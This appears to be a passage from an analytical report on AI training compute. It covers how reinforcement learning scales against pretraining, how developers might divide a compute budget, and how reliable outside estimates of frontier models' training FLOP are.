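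xAI's chart appeared only two months after the forecast. If it showed FLOP, RL had already caught up at one large developer. If it showed chip time, RL had caught up in cost but still lagged in arithmetic. Cursor's twentyfold increase between Composer 1 and 1.5 also fits the predicted pace, since it took only a few months.

DeepSeek's figures don't fit a tenfold increase every five months. At that rate, its RL compute would have grown more than a hundredfold in the little over ten months between R1 and V3.2, but its ratio rose from 5.5% to something over 10%. DeepSeek may have had too few chips to keep up with that rate, and V3.2's post-training could have been well above 10%, but nothing in its statement suggests a hundredfold increase. Gnani.AI's ratio shows that low ratios were still possible in late 2026, at least for a small developer with a specific aim.

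The forecast was also that RL would reach the compute of the largest training runs, not that it would match pretraining in any one model. Composer 2.5 may have used several times as much compute for RL as Moonshot used to train the base model, but that RL compute was at most 3.3e25 FLOP, about 5% of the 6.8e26 FLOP estimated for GPT-6 Astra. Of the models in the table, only Grok 4 can be used to test the forecast at the frontier, and the unit of its compute figure is unknown.

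The predicted slowdown is better supported, because there are too few chips to sustain the earlier growth. Suppose o3 used 1e24 FLOP for RL, a hypothetical figure, and OpenAI increased this tenfold every four months from April 2025 until it released Astra in September 2026. RL compute would have grown more than ten-thousandfold, to over 1e28 FLOP. A cluster of 400,000 GB200-class chips would need about a year to deliver that at 35% utilisation, and longer at the lower utilisation typical of RL. OpenAI reportedly trained Astra on 100,000 such chips, so RL growth must have slowed by then unless it started from much less than 1e24 FLOP.

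You's forecast therefore seems right about the direction and roughly right about the timing at xAI and Cursor. Whether RL has caught up at the developers with the largest budgets is still unconfirmed.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

None of these three companies has published an RL ratio for a flagship model. The best outside clue about OpenAI is a claim by SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base. By this account, all of OpenAI's gains over 18 months came from post-training and more RL.

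If that is right, pretraining compute stayed the same while RL grew, so the ratio of RL to pretraining compute rose by the same factor as RL. If the ratio were 1% for o1, for example, it would be 10% for o3 and 100% after another tenfold increase. But nobody outside OpenAI knows the starting value, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed that the models share a base. SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI has since solved its pretraining problems. A new, larger base model would lower the ratio even if RL kept growing.

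OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from August 2025, reports 2.1 million H100-hours for the training run but doesn't divide them between pretraining and RL. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has said only that both were important. If Astra's 100,000 chips spent half of a 90-day run on each, with pretraining at 35% utilisation and RL at 10%, RL would have used 29% as many FLOP as pretraining. The whole run would total 4.4e26 FLOP, about a third less than at 35% utilisation throughout.

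Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL, and that raising that from $100,000 to $1 million could bring large gains. He expected spending to rise quickly to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. Anthropic's listing documents don't show RL separately. Google reported in 2025 that it had increased the compute for RL in Gemini 2.5 but didn't say by how much.

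Satellite images and power figures can't fill this gap, because they show how many chips a site has but not what they are doing. RL makes the problem worse. A company can generate rollouts on the chips that serve its customers, as Cursor did, and then has to decide for itself how many of those chip-hours to count as training.

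## What does more reinforcement learning compute buy?

More reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model better at the kind of task it is trained on, but on a fixed set of tasks the gains level off. Whether extra RL is worth the compute depends on how high that plateau is, how soon the model reaches it, and what the same compute could have achieved in pretraining. Public evidence about the height and timing of the plateau is reasonably good, at least for small models, but evidence about how RL compares with pretraining is poor.

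### How the gains level off

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GB200 chip-hours on the question and combined the best choices they found into a training method called ScaleRL. In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the share of attempts that succeeded. They then fitted this formula to the results:

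R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL so far, which the team measured in chip-hours, and R is the pass rate at that point. R₀ is the pass rate before RL. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited RL compute, so A − R₀ is the most that RL can add. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain. B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. Going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 81 times at B = 1 and 9 times at B = 2.

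The formula gives an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The team usually left out the first 1,500 chip-hours, because early training often doesn't follow the curve.

| Run | C_mid (chip-hours) | B | Ceiling (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Longer rollouts (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
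| Larger batch (2,048 instead of 768) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout, 17 billion active parameters) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

Lowering C_mid or raising B gets the model to the same ceiling sooner, while raising A makes the final model better, even if progress is slower at first. These two effects are easy to confuse in a short trial. After 10,000 chip-hours, the standard run has made 93% of its possible gain and the larger-batch run only 46% of its own. If the model starts with a pass rate of 20–40%, the larger-batch run overtakes the standard one only after 30,000 to 45,000 chip-hours.

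The larger model had by far the highest ceiling, and it passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute. Calculating the model's last layer at 32-bit precision also raised the ceiling, from 52% to 61% in an early version of the method. Other choices, such as the order of the tasks or a penalty for long answers, mostly affected speed.

The effects don't simply add up, however. When the team reversed one choice at a time in its finished method, the ceiling stayed within the 2-percentage-point error margin, and the main differences were in speed. With the other choices in place, even the 32-bit calculation made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped Scout. A ceiling therefore applies only to a particular combination of training method, model and tasks, so a developer who adds new kinds of tasks starts a new curve.

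### Predicting a run from its first half

The longest run took 100,000 chip-hours. The team fitted the formula to the first 50,000 and predicted a ceiling of 64.5%. The second half followed the predicted curve closely, and a fit to all the data gave a ceiling of 65.5%. A power law, the type of curve researchers use for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same first half.

The forecast succeeded, but it was easier than it sounds, because it was mostly a prediction that the curve would keep flattening. By the formula, the model had made 93% of its possible gain at 50,000 chip-hours and 98% at 100,000. Predicting the ceiling from the first 5,000 chip-hours, when the model had made about a fifth of the gain, would be much more useful to a developer and probably much harder.

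The curve also shows that another tenfold increase in compute, to a million chip-hours, would add at most 1.5 percentage points, which is less than the error margin. To benefit from that much compute, the developer would need a larger model, longer rollouts or new tasks.

A 100,000-chip cluster does 100,000 chip-hours of work in one hour, so even the longest run was tiny by the standards of the largest developers. It also used only mathematics problems. The team saw gains on an outside mathematics exam, and a joint run on mathematics and code followed similar curves. But with small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving while the pass rate on the held-out problems still rose, so predicting that pass rate is not enough to predict how useful the model will be.

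### More tasks, more attempts or more steps

A developer can spend the same RL budget in several ways. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measure the budget in rollouts:

total rollouts = tasks per step × rollouts per task × steps.

For example, a run of 256,000 rollouts can have 1,000 steps with 8 rollouts for each of 32 tasks, or 125 steps with 64 rollouts for each. The first plan updates the model eight times as often, but the second bases each update on much better information about each task. The team used about 120,000 H200-hours to compare such plans on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

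The best number of rollouts (attempts) per task rose with the compute budget, then levelled off. In the main experiment, with 32 tasks per step, it levelled off at 512 on easy tasks, which the model already solved in 30–60% of attempts. Raising the number to 2,048 gave no improvement. On hard tasks, which the model solved in at most 6% of attempts, the best number levelled off earlier, and 512 gave a worse final result. Many of the extra attempts went to tasks the model could not solve, and it learned nothing from those.

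Extra rollouts made the model more likely to succeed in all four of four attempts on easy tasks, and increased the number of hard tasks it could solve at least once in four attempts. Cheng and colleagues also found that training on one task can undo progress on another, and that more rollouts per task spread the progress more evenly.

Khatri and colleagues found almost no effect when they varied the number of rollouts per task from 8 to 32. The two results are compatible because Khatri and colleagues tested a narrow range and kept the total number of rollouts per step fixed, so more rollouts per task meant fewer tasks per step.

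The result matters for large clusters, which need many rollouts per step to use all their chips. The worked example of RL on a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 512 tasks per step and 16 rollouts per task, would occupy fewer than 1,000 chips over 23 days. With 512 rollouts per task, it could occupy about 31,000. But that would be 262,000 rollouts per step, four times the largest batch that Cheng and colleagues tested. Their results suggest that the benefit of more rollouts per task stops growing at some point unless the developer also adds tasks.

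Their formula leaves out the compute for updates and grading. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) compares runs that split a fixed budget differently among rollouts, updates and grading, and finds that runs with similar total FLOP can end with different rewards. Total FLOP therefore predicts the result of RL less well than the result of pretraining, even setting aside chip utilisation.

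### Ord's 10,000-to-100 rule

The studies above used small models. For frontier models, the main public evidence is a few charts OpenAI showed when it launched its reasoning models o1 and o3. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses these charts to compare two ways of improving a reasoning model: more RL during training, and more inference, which means letting the finished model generate more tokens before it answers.

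The charts show scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, against the logarithm of compute.

| Chart | Increase in compute | Score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, more inference | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, more RL | 100 times | 33% to 66% | about 17 |
| o1 and o3, more RL | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | about 16 |

Ord describes the slope for RL as almost exactly half the slope for inference, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases in inference compute (100 times as much) or four in RL compute (10,000 times as much). More generally, multiplying RL compute by some factor improves performance as much as multiplying inference compute by the square root of that factor, so ten times the RL compute has the same effect as about three times the inference compute.

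The percentages in the table give a somewhat smaller number than 10,000. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 60 points takes about 4,300 times the compute, and at the slope of the o3 chart it takes about 7,400 times. The rule is accurate only to within a factor of about two, even if the charts are accurate.

Ord also checks the rule against other comparisons. o3 used about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and it reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 likewise needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other benchmarks. This is weaker evidence, because it supports the rule only if GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3, and OpenAI hasn't published that figure.

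Ord also argues that RL has helped mainly by teaching models to make good use of long reasoning. He compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, from which it probably derives. Most of the improvement came from reasoning about 30 times as long, and only a small part remained when both models used the same number of tokens. A developer pays for RL once but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

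RL may plausibly learn slowly because it gets little information from each rollout. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an earlier essay by Ord from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that in pretraining, every token of text gives the model something to learn from. In RL, a rollout of 20,000 tokens may earn only a pass or a fail, which is at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. But the one bit from a rollout can convey something important, such as whether a proof is correct, so the comparison doesn't show how much the model improves.

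### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agreed that increasing inference compute is often more efficient than increasing RL compute for tasks a model can solve at all. But it advised readers to take the figure of 10,000 "with a grain of salt".

Ord reads slopes from only a handful of points, all from one company's models on one mathematics exam, which limits the strength of the evidence. The lack of numbers on the charts' compute axis is a smaller problem, because Ord reproduces a later version of the o1 chart that shows relative compute and confirms that each panel covers a factor of about 100.

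The second, more serious objection is that RL methods have probably improved since o1 and o3, partly because developers now have better and more varied tasks. Epoch AI notes that ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, an older method. If OpenAI had doubled its slope in the same way, scaling RL would improve performance as much as scaling inference, and Ord's factor of 10,000 would fall to 100. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient at first, because RL was a small part of the training bill.

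The ScaleRL result can't settle this, since it comes from a small model and far less compute. Its curves also have a different shape. The 100,000-chip-hour run went from 10% to 90% of its possible gain with about a 13-fold increase in compute, while OpenAI's charts show steady improvement over a 10,000-fold increase. These results can both be right if OpenAI kept adding tasks or changing its methods, because the long, shallow line on its chart would then combine several steeper curves. The slope of that line would depend on how fast OpenAI could produce good tasks as well as on compute.

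Epoch AI also doubts that long answers will stay expensive. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 but only 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Falling costs help users who are content with today's abilities, but a developer who wants the best possible results this year still has to pay for the long answers.

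### Why the first gains were cheap

If a developer with an RL ratio of r multiplies RL by ten and leaves pretraining alone, total training compute grows by a factor of

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r).

| RL ratio before | RL ratio after | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 10 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 100 | 9.2 times |

If Ord's rule holds throughout, each step in the table brings the same improvement, equivalent to using about three times as many tokens. The first step takes 9% more training compute and the third takes 450% more. With a pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP, the three steps raise the ratio of RL to pretraining compute from 0.01 to 10 and take an extra 9e25, 9e26 and 9e27 FLOP. A cluster of 300,000 GB200-class chips delivers 2.0e27 FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation, so the first step would take four days and the third more than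 a year. At 10% utilisation, which is more typical of RL, the third would take almost four years.

In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to a ratio of 1. He expected one or two more jumps in reasoning from ten or a hundred times more RL, after which gains would no longer be cheap. The arithmetic supports his point about cost, whatever the slope is. It doesn't show that further RL would be a bad investment, because that depends on what the same money would buy elsewhere.

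Epoch AI roughly estimates that reasoning training could replace a tenfold increase in pretraining. The estimate covers a single jump from the old methods to the new ones, so it doesn't measure how much further RL would add.

Suppose a developer has spent $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on RL, as in Epoch AI's illustration, and wants another improvement of the same size. It could spend another $180 million to raise pretraining to $200 million, or it could scale up RL instead. To compare the two, Ord combines his rule with older estimates that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference. This gives an educated guess that 100 times more pretraining is worth a million times more RL, and that ten times more pretraining is worth 1,000 times more RL.

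| Assumption about RL | RL increase that matches ten times the pretraining | RL cost, starting from $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's estimate | 1,000 times | $2 billion |
| Twice Ord's slope | 32 times | $63 million |
| Same slope as pretraining | 10 times | $20 million |

On Ord's estimate of the slope, the developer should go back to pretraining. At twice that slope, RL still takes only about a third as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI suggests that better methods could double the slope, which would reverse the conclusion. Nobody outside the large developers knows which row is closest to the truth.

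The comparison also assumes that RL and pretraining improve the same abilities. Epoch AI points out that RL lets models complete some tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. If a model can learn to operate a computer for several hours only through practice, extra text can't replace that practice. A developer that has run out of good text also can't simply go back to pretraining, even if pretraining would improve the model more per FLOP.

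### How to divide a budget

In his lecture for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip designer Reiner Pope argues that a developer should split its spending about equally among pretraining, RL and serving the model to users. He relies on the rule of thumb that when one cost falls as another rises, their sum is often smallest where the two are about equal. For example, x + 1/x has its minimum at x = 1, where both terms are 1. Training and serving costs trade off in roughly this way because more training can make a smaller model good enough, and a smaller model costs less to serve.

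The rule isn't exact. If one cost grows as x^p and the other shrinks as 1/x^q, their sum is smallest when p times the first cost equals q times the second, so the costs are equal at the minimum only if p = q. Dwarkesh Patel suggests instead spending half the money on serving and a quarter each on pretraining and RL. Pope considers this version equally valid and says his own inputs involve guesswork.

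If performance rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in pretraining, and by a third of that amount with each tenfold increase in RL (Ord's slope), the best split of the training budget is three quarters for pretraining and a quarter for RL. With twice Ord's slope, RL's share rises to 40%, and with equal slopes it is half. Even on a pessimistic view of RL, its best share is much larger than the few percent that developers spent at first, but this calculation makes it hard to justify spending several times as much on RL as on pretraining.

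Pope's split divides cost, which for a single cluster means chip time. The cluster of 300,000 GB200-class chips provides 648 million chip-hours in 90 days. The table shows how much compute it delivers under different splits, assuming 35% utilisation for pretraining and 10% for RL.

| Share of chip time (pretraining / RL / serving) | Pretraining compute | RL compute | Total training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
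| 100 / 0 / 0 | 2.0e27 FLOP | none | 2.0e27 FLOP |
| 75 / 25 / 0 (Ord's slope) | 1.5e27 | 1.5e26 | 1.7e27 |
| 50 / 50 / 0 | 1.0e27 | 2.9e26 | 1.3e27 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 (Pope) | 6.8e26 | 1.9e26 | 8.7e26 |
| 25 / 25 / 50 (Patel) | 5.1e26 | 1.5e26 | 6.6e26 |

With Pope's split, the cluster uses less than half of its 2.0e27 FLOP for training. Pretraining gets 6.8e26 FLOP, the same amount it would get from 100,000 chips that only did pretraining. In practice, most serving happens after training, possibly on other chips, so the developer could instead use the 50 / 50 split for 90 days and set aside another 324 million chip-hours for serving later.

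### Smaller models and more data

The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter doesn't include the compute used to generate rollouts and answer users, which also rises with the number of active parameters. If RL and serving take two thirds of the compute budget, it makes sense to train a smaller model on more data than the rule suggests.

Pope estimates that developers pretrain on 100 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla rule recommends. He guesses that a frontier model serves 50 million tokens per second for two months, or roughly 200 trillion tokens. If developers spend equally on pretraining and serving, the number of pretraining tokens should be similar, and Patel had heard a figure of 150 trillion for one model. The Chinchilla rule recommends only 2 trillion for a model with 100 billion active parameters. All these inputs are guesses or rumours.

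On the larger cluster, with 6.8e26 FLOP for pretraining, the Chinchilla rule recommends a dense model with 2.4 trillion parameters and 48 trillion tokens. If the developer instead uses 200 trillion tokens, the same compute can train a model with about 570 billion active parameters, at 18 times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla recommends. Generating each token then takes about a quarter as much compute, both in RL and for users. Reducing the model to 100 billion active parameters with the same pretraining compute would require over 1,100 trillion tokens, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for the whole indexed web.

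At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, the RL budget of 1.9e26 FLOP would cover about 43 trillion tokens on the 570-billion-parameter model. If serving also ran at 10% utilisation, it would generate about 170 trillion tokens in its third of the chip time. That is close to the amount of pretraining data, as Pope expected.

The supply of tasks could limit training more than the supply of chips. With sessions of 100,000 tokens and 16 attempts per task, the developer would need 27 million tasks to train without reusing any. With 512 attempts per task, the highest number that helped in Cheng and colleagues' main experiment, it would need about 840,000. A developer short of tasks could also reuse them, as Khatri and colleagues did, until the model stops improving on new ones.

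### What is known about the best split

The closest thing to a direct test is *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), in which Shen, Li and colleagues pretrained small language models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning and then used RL on chess puzzles. For several model sizes, they started RL from different stages of pretraining and compared the results at equal total compute.

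The best share of compute to use for RL grew with the total compute budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, it rose from 5% to 32% of the FLOP. With a small budget, the model did better if nearly all the compute went into pretraining, because RL from a weak starting point was inefficient. Once the model was good enough, more pretraining helped less and RL helped more.

Reinforcement learning (RL) takes more compute when a model starts out weak, because fewer of its attempts earn a reward. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a theoretical model of a simple learner that gets a reward only if it makes every decision in a series correctly. With six decisions and a 50% chance of getting each one right, it earns a reward in 1.6% of attempts. At 90% per decision, it earns one in 53%. Pretraining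 and fine-tuning raise the success rate, so the learner learns more from each RL attempt.

The two studies disagree about how RL's best share of the budget changes as the budget grows. It kept rising in the chess experiments, but in the theoretical model it can rise over one range of budgets and fall over another, and it also depends on how many errors the fine-tuning data contain. In the simple calculation with fixed slopes, the share doesn't change with the budget.

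With Pope's split, RL accounts for 22% of the training FLOP, which is within the range from the chess experiments. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the largest pretraining budget in those experiments was 6.5e19 FLOP, about a thirty-millionth of what 300,000 chips can deliver. The best split also depended on how success was measured. When Shen and colleagues gave the model 16 attempts at each puzzle and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, extra pretraining was often a better use of compute than extra RL.

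They also tested a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematics. Versions with more pretraining reached higher scores with the same RL compute and improved faster during RL. This is evidence that pretraining and RL reinforce each other, but because the test used only one model size, it doesn't show how best to divide compute between them.

Scaling laws for pretraining usually don't cover RL, while Khatri and colleagues measured RL from fixed starting models and leave its link to pretraining compute for future work. To find the best split of compute between pretraining and RL at the frontier, a developer would have to pretrain several large models with different amounts of compute, continue each with RL until the gains flatten, and count the chip-hours for both stages. It would also have to repeat the comparison for different kinds of tasks, since RL may help far more with operating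 a computer than with recalling facts. Pope assumes that the large developers have better data on this than he does, but none appears to have published it.

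## How reliable are public estimates of training compute?

When a developer publishes a model's active parameters and training tokens, outsiders can usually work out its pretraining compute to within 10 or 20%. When they have to estimate it from hardware, prices or test scores, they are often off by a factor of two or three. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish these numbers for their flagship models, so estimates for the models of most interest to the public are the least reliable.

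### Four methods and their weak points

As of mid-2025, Epoch AI's list of large models covers 33 models that probably took at least 1e25 FLOP to train. It includes examples of all four common methods.

| Method | Example | Estimate | Epoch AI's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 FLOP | high-precision |
| Hardware and time | GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | low-precision |
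| Reported cost | Mistral Large | 1.1e25 | low-precision |
| Benchmark scores | Claude 3 Opus | 1.6e25 | low-precision |

The 6 × N × D rule estimates training compute from a model's parameter count (N) and the number of tokens it was trained on (D). Its main weakness is that N and D may be uncertain. Epoch AI used the rule for Aramco's Metabrain model but labels the result low-precision.

**Hardware and time.** The GPT-4 estimate depends on second-hand reports. If the leak about 25,000 A100s is right, the cluster could have done 6.4e25 FLOP in 95 days at its 16-bit peak, so the estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP implies a utilisation of 33%. Training compute can be uncertain even when the chip time is known exactly. MedBERT's developers reported training the small medical model on one V100 chip for a week but didn't give the numerical precision, and Epoch AI says this omission alone could change the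 compute estimate by a factor of four.

**Reported cost.** Dividing the reported cost by a price per chip-hour gives chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts to FLOP. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $40 million at $4 per H100-hour, with 30% utilisation in BF16, the total is 1.1e25 FLOP. If it means $80 million at $2 per H100-hour, with 50% utilisation in FP8, the total is 1.4e26 FLOP, or 13 times as much.

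A cost figure may also cover more than one training run. According to the estimate discussed earlier, only about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute went to final training runs.

Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the model's score. It uses the median across benchmarks as its estimate. To test the method, Epoch removed models with known compute from the data and tried to predict their compute. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average (90% interval 1.1 to 5.0). The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was about a third too low. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high, presumably because DeepSeek's methods got more performance out of each FLOP than those of the comparison models.

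The methods sometimes give different estimates for the same model. Epoch AI's benchmark estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4e25 FLOP. The cost range discussed earlier, $200 million to $500 million, suggests 1.2e26 to 3.1e26 FLOP, which is two to five times as much. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the benchmark estimate of 3.6e25 FLOP falls within the cost-based range, but that range is so wide that the agreement is only weak evidence for the estimate.

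An error in one estimate can also carry over to another. Inflection AI said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4e24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI lists 1.0e25 FLOP instead, because Inflection AI had reported that much for the weaker Inflection-2. If the GPT-4 estimate is too low, the figure for Inflection-2.5 probably is too.

### What the precision labels mean

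Epoch AI's database documentation defines three confidence labels as 90% intervals. "Confident" means the true value is probably within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. A "Likely" estimate of 1e26 FLOP therefore has a 90% interval of 1e25 to 1e27 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, these intervals date from June 2024.

The list of large models labels estimates "high-precision", "low-precision" or "speculative", and these labels don't match the database's exactly. GPT-4 is low-precision in the list, but the database documentation gives it as an example of a speculative estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also low-precision in the list, but its range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26, about a factor of 3 either way, would count as "Confident" in the database. Where Epoch AI gives a range, the range is a better guide than the label.

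Nine of the 33 models have the high-precision label, and none of those is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Another ten are labelled speculative, and eight of these have no figure, only a judgement that training probably took more than 1e25 FLOP.

Epoch AI's wider database has similar gaps. It has a training compute value for 38% of its 3,731 models, a chip count for 23% and a training time for 15%. Only 63 models, or 2%, have a utilisation figure, so most estimates based on hardware have to use an assumed one. Epoch AI reports that 44 of 70 notable base models from 2023 had a compute value. Outsiders also learn of a model only when its developer announces it, so there may be training runs larger than the largest known one.

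### An error calculation

Suppose an outsider wants to estimate a pretraining run on a cluster of about 100,000 GB200-class chips. All the ranges below are assumptions.

| Input | Central value | Known within a factor of | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | 1.1 | 91,000–110,000 |
| Utilisation (BF16) | 35% | 1.4 | 25–49% |
| Duration | 90 days | 1.6 | 56–144 days |
| Share of the cluster used | 75% | 1.3 | 58–98% |

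The central estimate is 5.1e26 FLOP. If all four inputs were too low by their full factors, the true total would be 3.2 times as high, since 1.1 × 1.4 × 1.6 × 1.3 ≈ 3.2. But independent errors partly cancel, so the combined factor is smaller:

combined factor = exp(√((ln 1.1)² + (ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.6)² + (ln 1.3)²)) ≈ 1.9.

The pretraining total is therefore between about 2.7e26 and 9.7e26 FLOP. Most of the uncertainty comes from the duration of the run. Knowing the exact duration would reduce the uncertainty factor from 1.9 to 1.5, while knowing the exact number of chips would hardly change it. Counting chips more accurately from satellite images therefore barely improves an estimate of training compute unless the duration is also known.

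However, the errors may not be independent. For example, someone who assumes that a training run lasted from the cluster's opening to the model's release may overestimate both the run's duration and the share of the cluster in use.

Reinforcement learning adds another unknown. If the 90 days cover only pretraining and the RL ratio in FLOP is between 0.1 and 1, total training compute is 1.1 to 2 times the pretraining figure. If we treat this as one more independent error around a midpoint of 7.6e26 FLOP, the combined error factor rises from 1.9 to 2.0, and the range becomes 3.7e26 to 1.5e27 FLOP.

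If the 90 days cover both pretraining and RL, a higher ratio of RL to pretraining compute lowers total compute, because RL uses the chips less efficiently. With pretraining at 35% utilisation and RL at 10%, average utilisation is 29% at a ratio of 0.1 and 16% at a ratio of 1.

| What the 90 days cover | Total at an RL ratio of 0.1 | Total at an RL ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 5.6e26 FLOP | 1.0e27 FLOP |
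| Pretraining and RL | 4.2e26 | 2.3e26 |

Even with every hardware input fixed at its central value, estimates of total training compute can differ by a factor of 4.5, depending on the amount of RL and on which training stages the reported duration covers. Press reports rarely specify the stages. Estimates can differ further depending on whether they count compute used for synthetic data or other models.

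### Two estimates of Grok 3

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI put above 1e26 FLOP. Epoch labels its estimate of 4.6e26 high-precision and bases it on training time, available hardware and statements from xAI and Elon Musk. Another outside estimate is about 3e26, a third lower.

The lower estimate, 3e26 FLOP, assumes 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation for three months. xAI finished its first 100,000 chips in early September 2024 and needed 92 days to add another 100,000, so the second batch can't have been ready before early December. Pretraining was over by January. The first batch could therefore have run for about 120 days, which gives 4.1e26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. To reach the higher estimate, 4.6e26 FLOP, xAI would have needed 45% utilisation for the whole period or used some of the second batch. That is possible but leaves little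 room for delays, whereas the lower estimate leaves room for about a month of them.

xAI's own comparisons with Grok 2 also point in two directions. A team member said that Grok 3 had ten times the compute of Grok 2, and Musk said 15 times. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2 is 3.0e25 FLOP, so the two multiples give 3.0e26 and 4.5e26, almost exactly the two outside estimates. Musk also said that xAI had trained Grok 2 on fewer than 8,000 GPUs. He may have been comparing numbers of chips, since 100,000 is 15 times 6,700.

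A later estimate gives some support to the lower figure for Grok 3's pretraining, 3e26 FLOP. In July 2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. If xAI built Grok 4 on the same pretraining run as Grok 3, a base of 4.6e26 leaves only 0.4e26 for RL, or 9% of pretraining. That fits poorly with xAI's chart, which showed equal compute for the two stages, even if the chart measured chip time. A base of 3e26 would leave 2e26 for RL, or 67%, which is closer to the chart. Both totals are rounded, and Grok 4 may have had a different base, so this comparison is not conclusive.

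The two estimates differ by a factor of 1.5, which is less than the combined error in the calculation above. Both put Grok 3 well above the 1e26 threshold in US state laws. The difference matters more for measuring growth in training compute, because one large model can noticeably change the trend at the frontier.

### Checks against published figures

The best test of a compute estimate would be to compare it with a total that the developer published later. No developer of a closed flagship model appears to have published one, so the available tests are less direct.

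Two methods of estimating training compute give similar results for Microsoft's MAI-Base-1, the base model of MAI-Thinking-1. Its parameters and tokens give 6.3e24 FLOP, as calculated earlier. Lockwood's *MAI-1* lists 3.76 million chip-hours, which seems to leave out the time lost to failures. At the reported utilisation of 20%, those hours deliver 6.8e24 FLOP, 7% more than the first estimate. The agreement is partly circular, because developers calculate utilisation from parameters and tokens.

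Without the reported utilisation, an outsider who knew the exact number of chips and hours could have overestimated this pretraining run's compute by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7. Assuming Epoch AI's typical utilisation range of 30–50% gives 1.0e25 to 1.7e25 FLOP. That would put the run above the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP, when the real figure was about a third below it.

### Are there estimates for closed models from 2026?

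Public estimates of training compute are rough, and their quality depends on what the developer has disclosed. The estimate of 6.8e26 to 9.1e26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra relies on unconfirmed press reports, so the error calculation above applies to it almost unchanged.

Microsoft has disclosed more about its next base model, MAI-Base-2, although it plans to license the weights only to trusted partners. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), the company pretrained it on 16,000 GB200s for 38 days in August and September. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active. The number of training tokens isn't public, but it can be estimated for each possible compute total by dividing that total by six times the number of active parameters.

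| Assumed utilisation (BF16) | Pretraining compute | Implied training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as for MAI-Base-1 | 2.6e25 FLOP | 55 trillion |
| 35%, the base case | 4.6e25 | 96 trillion |

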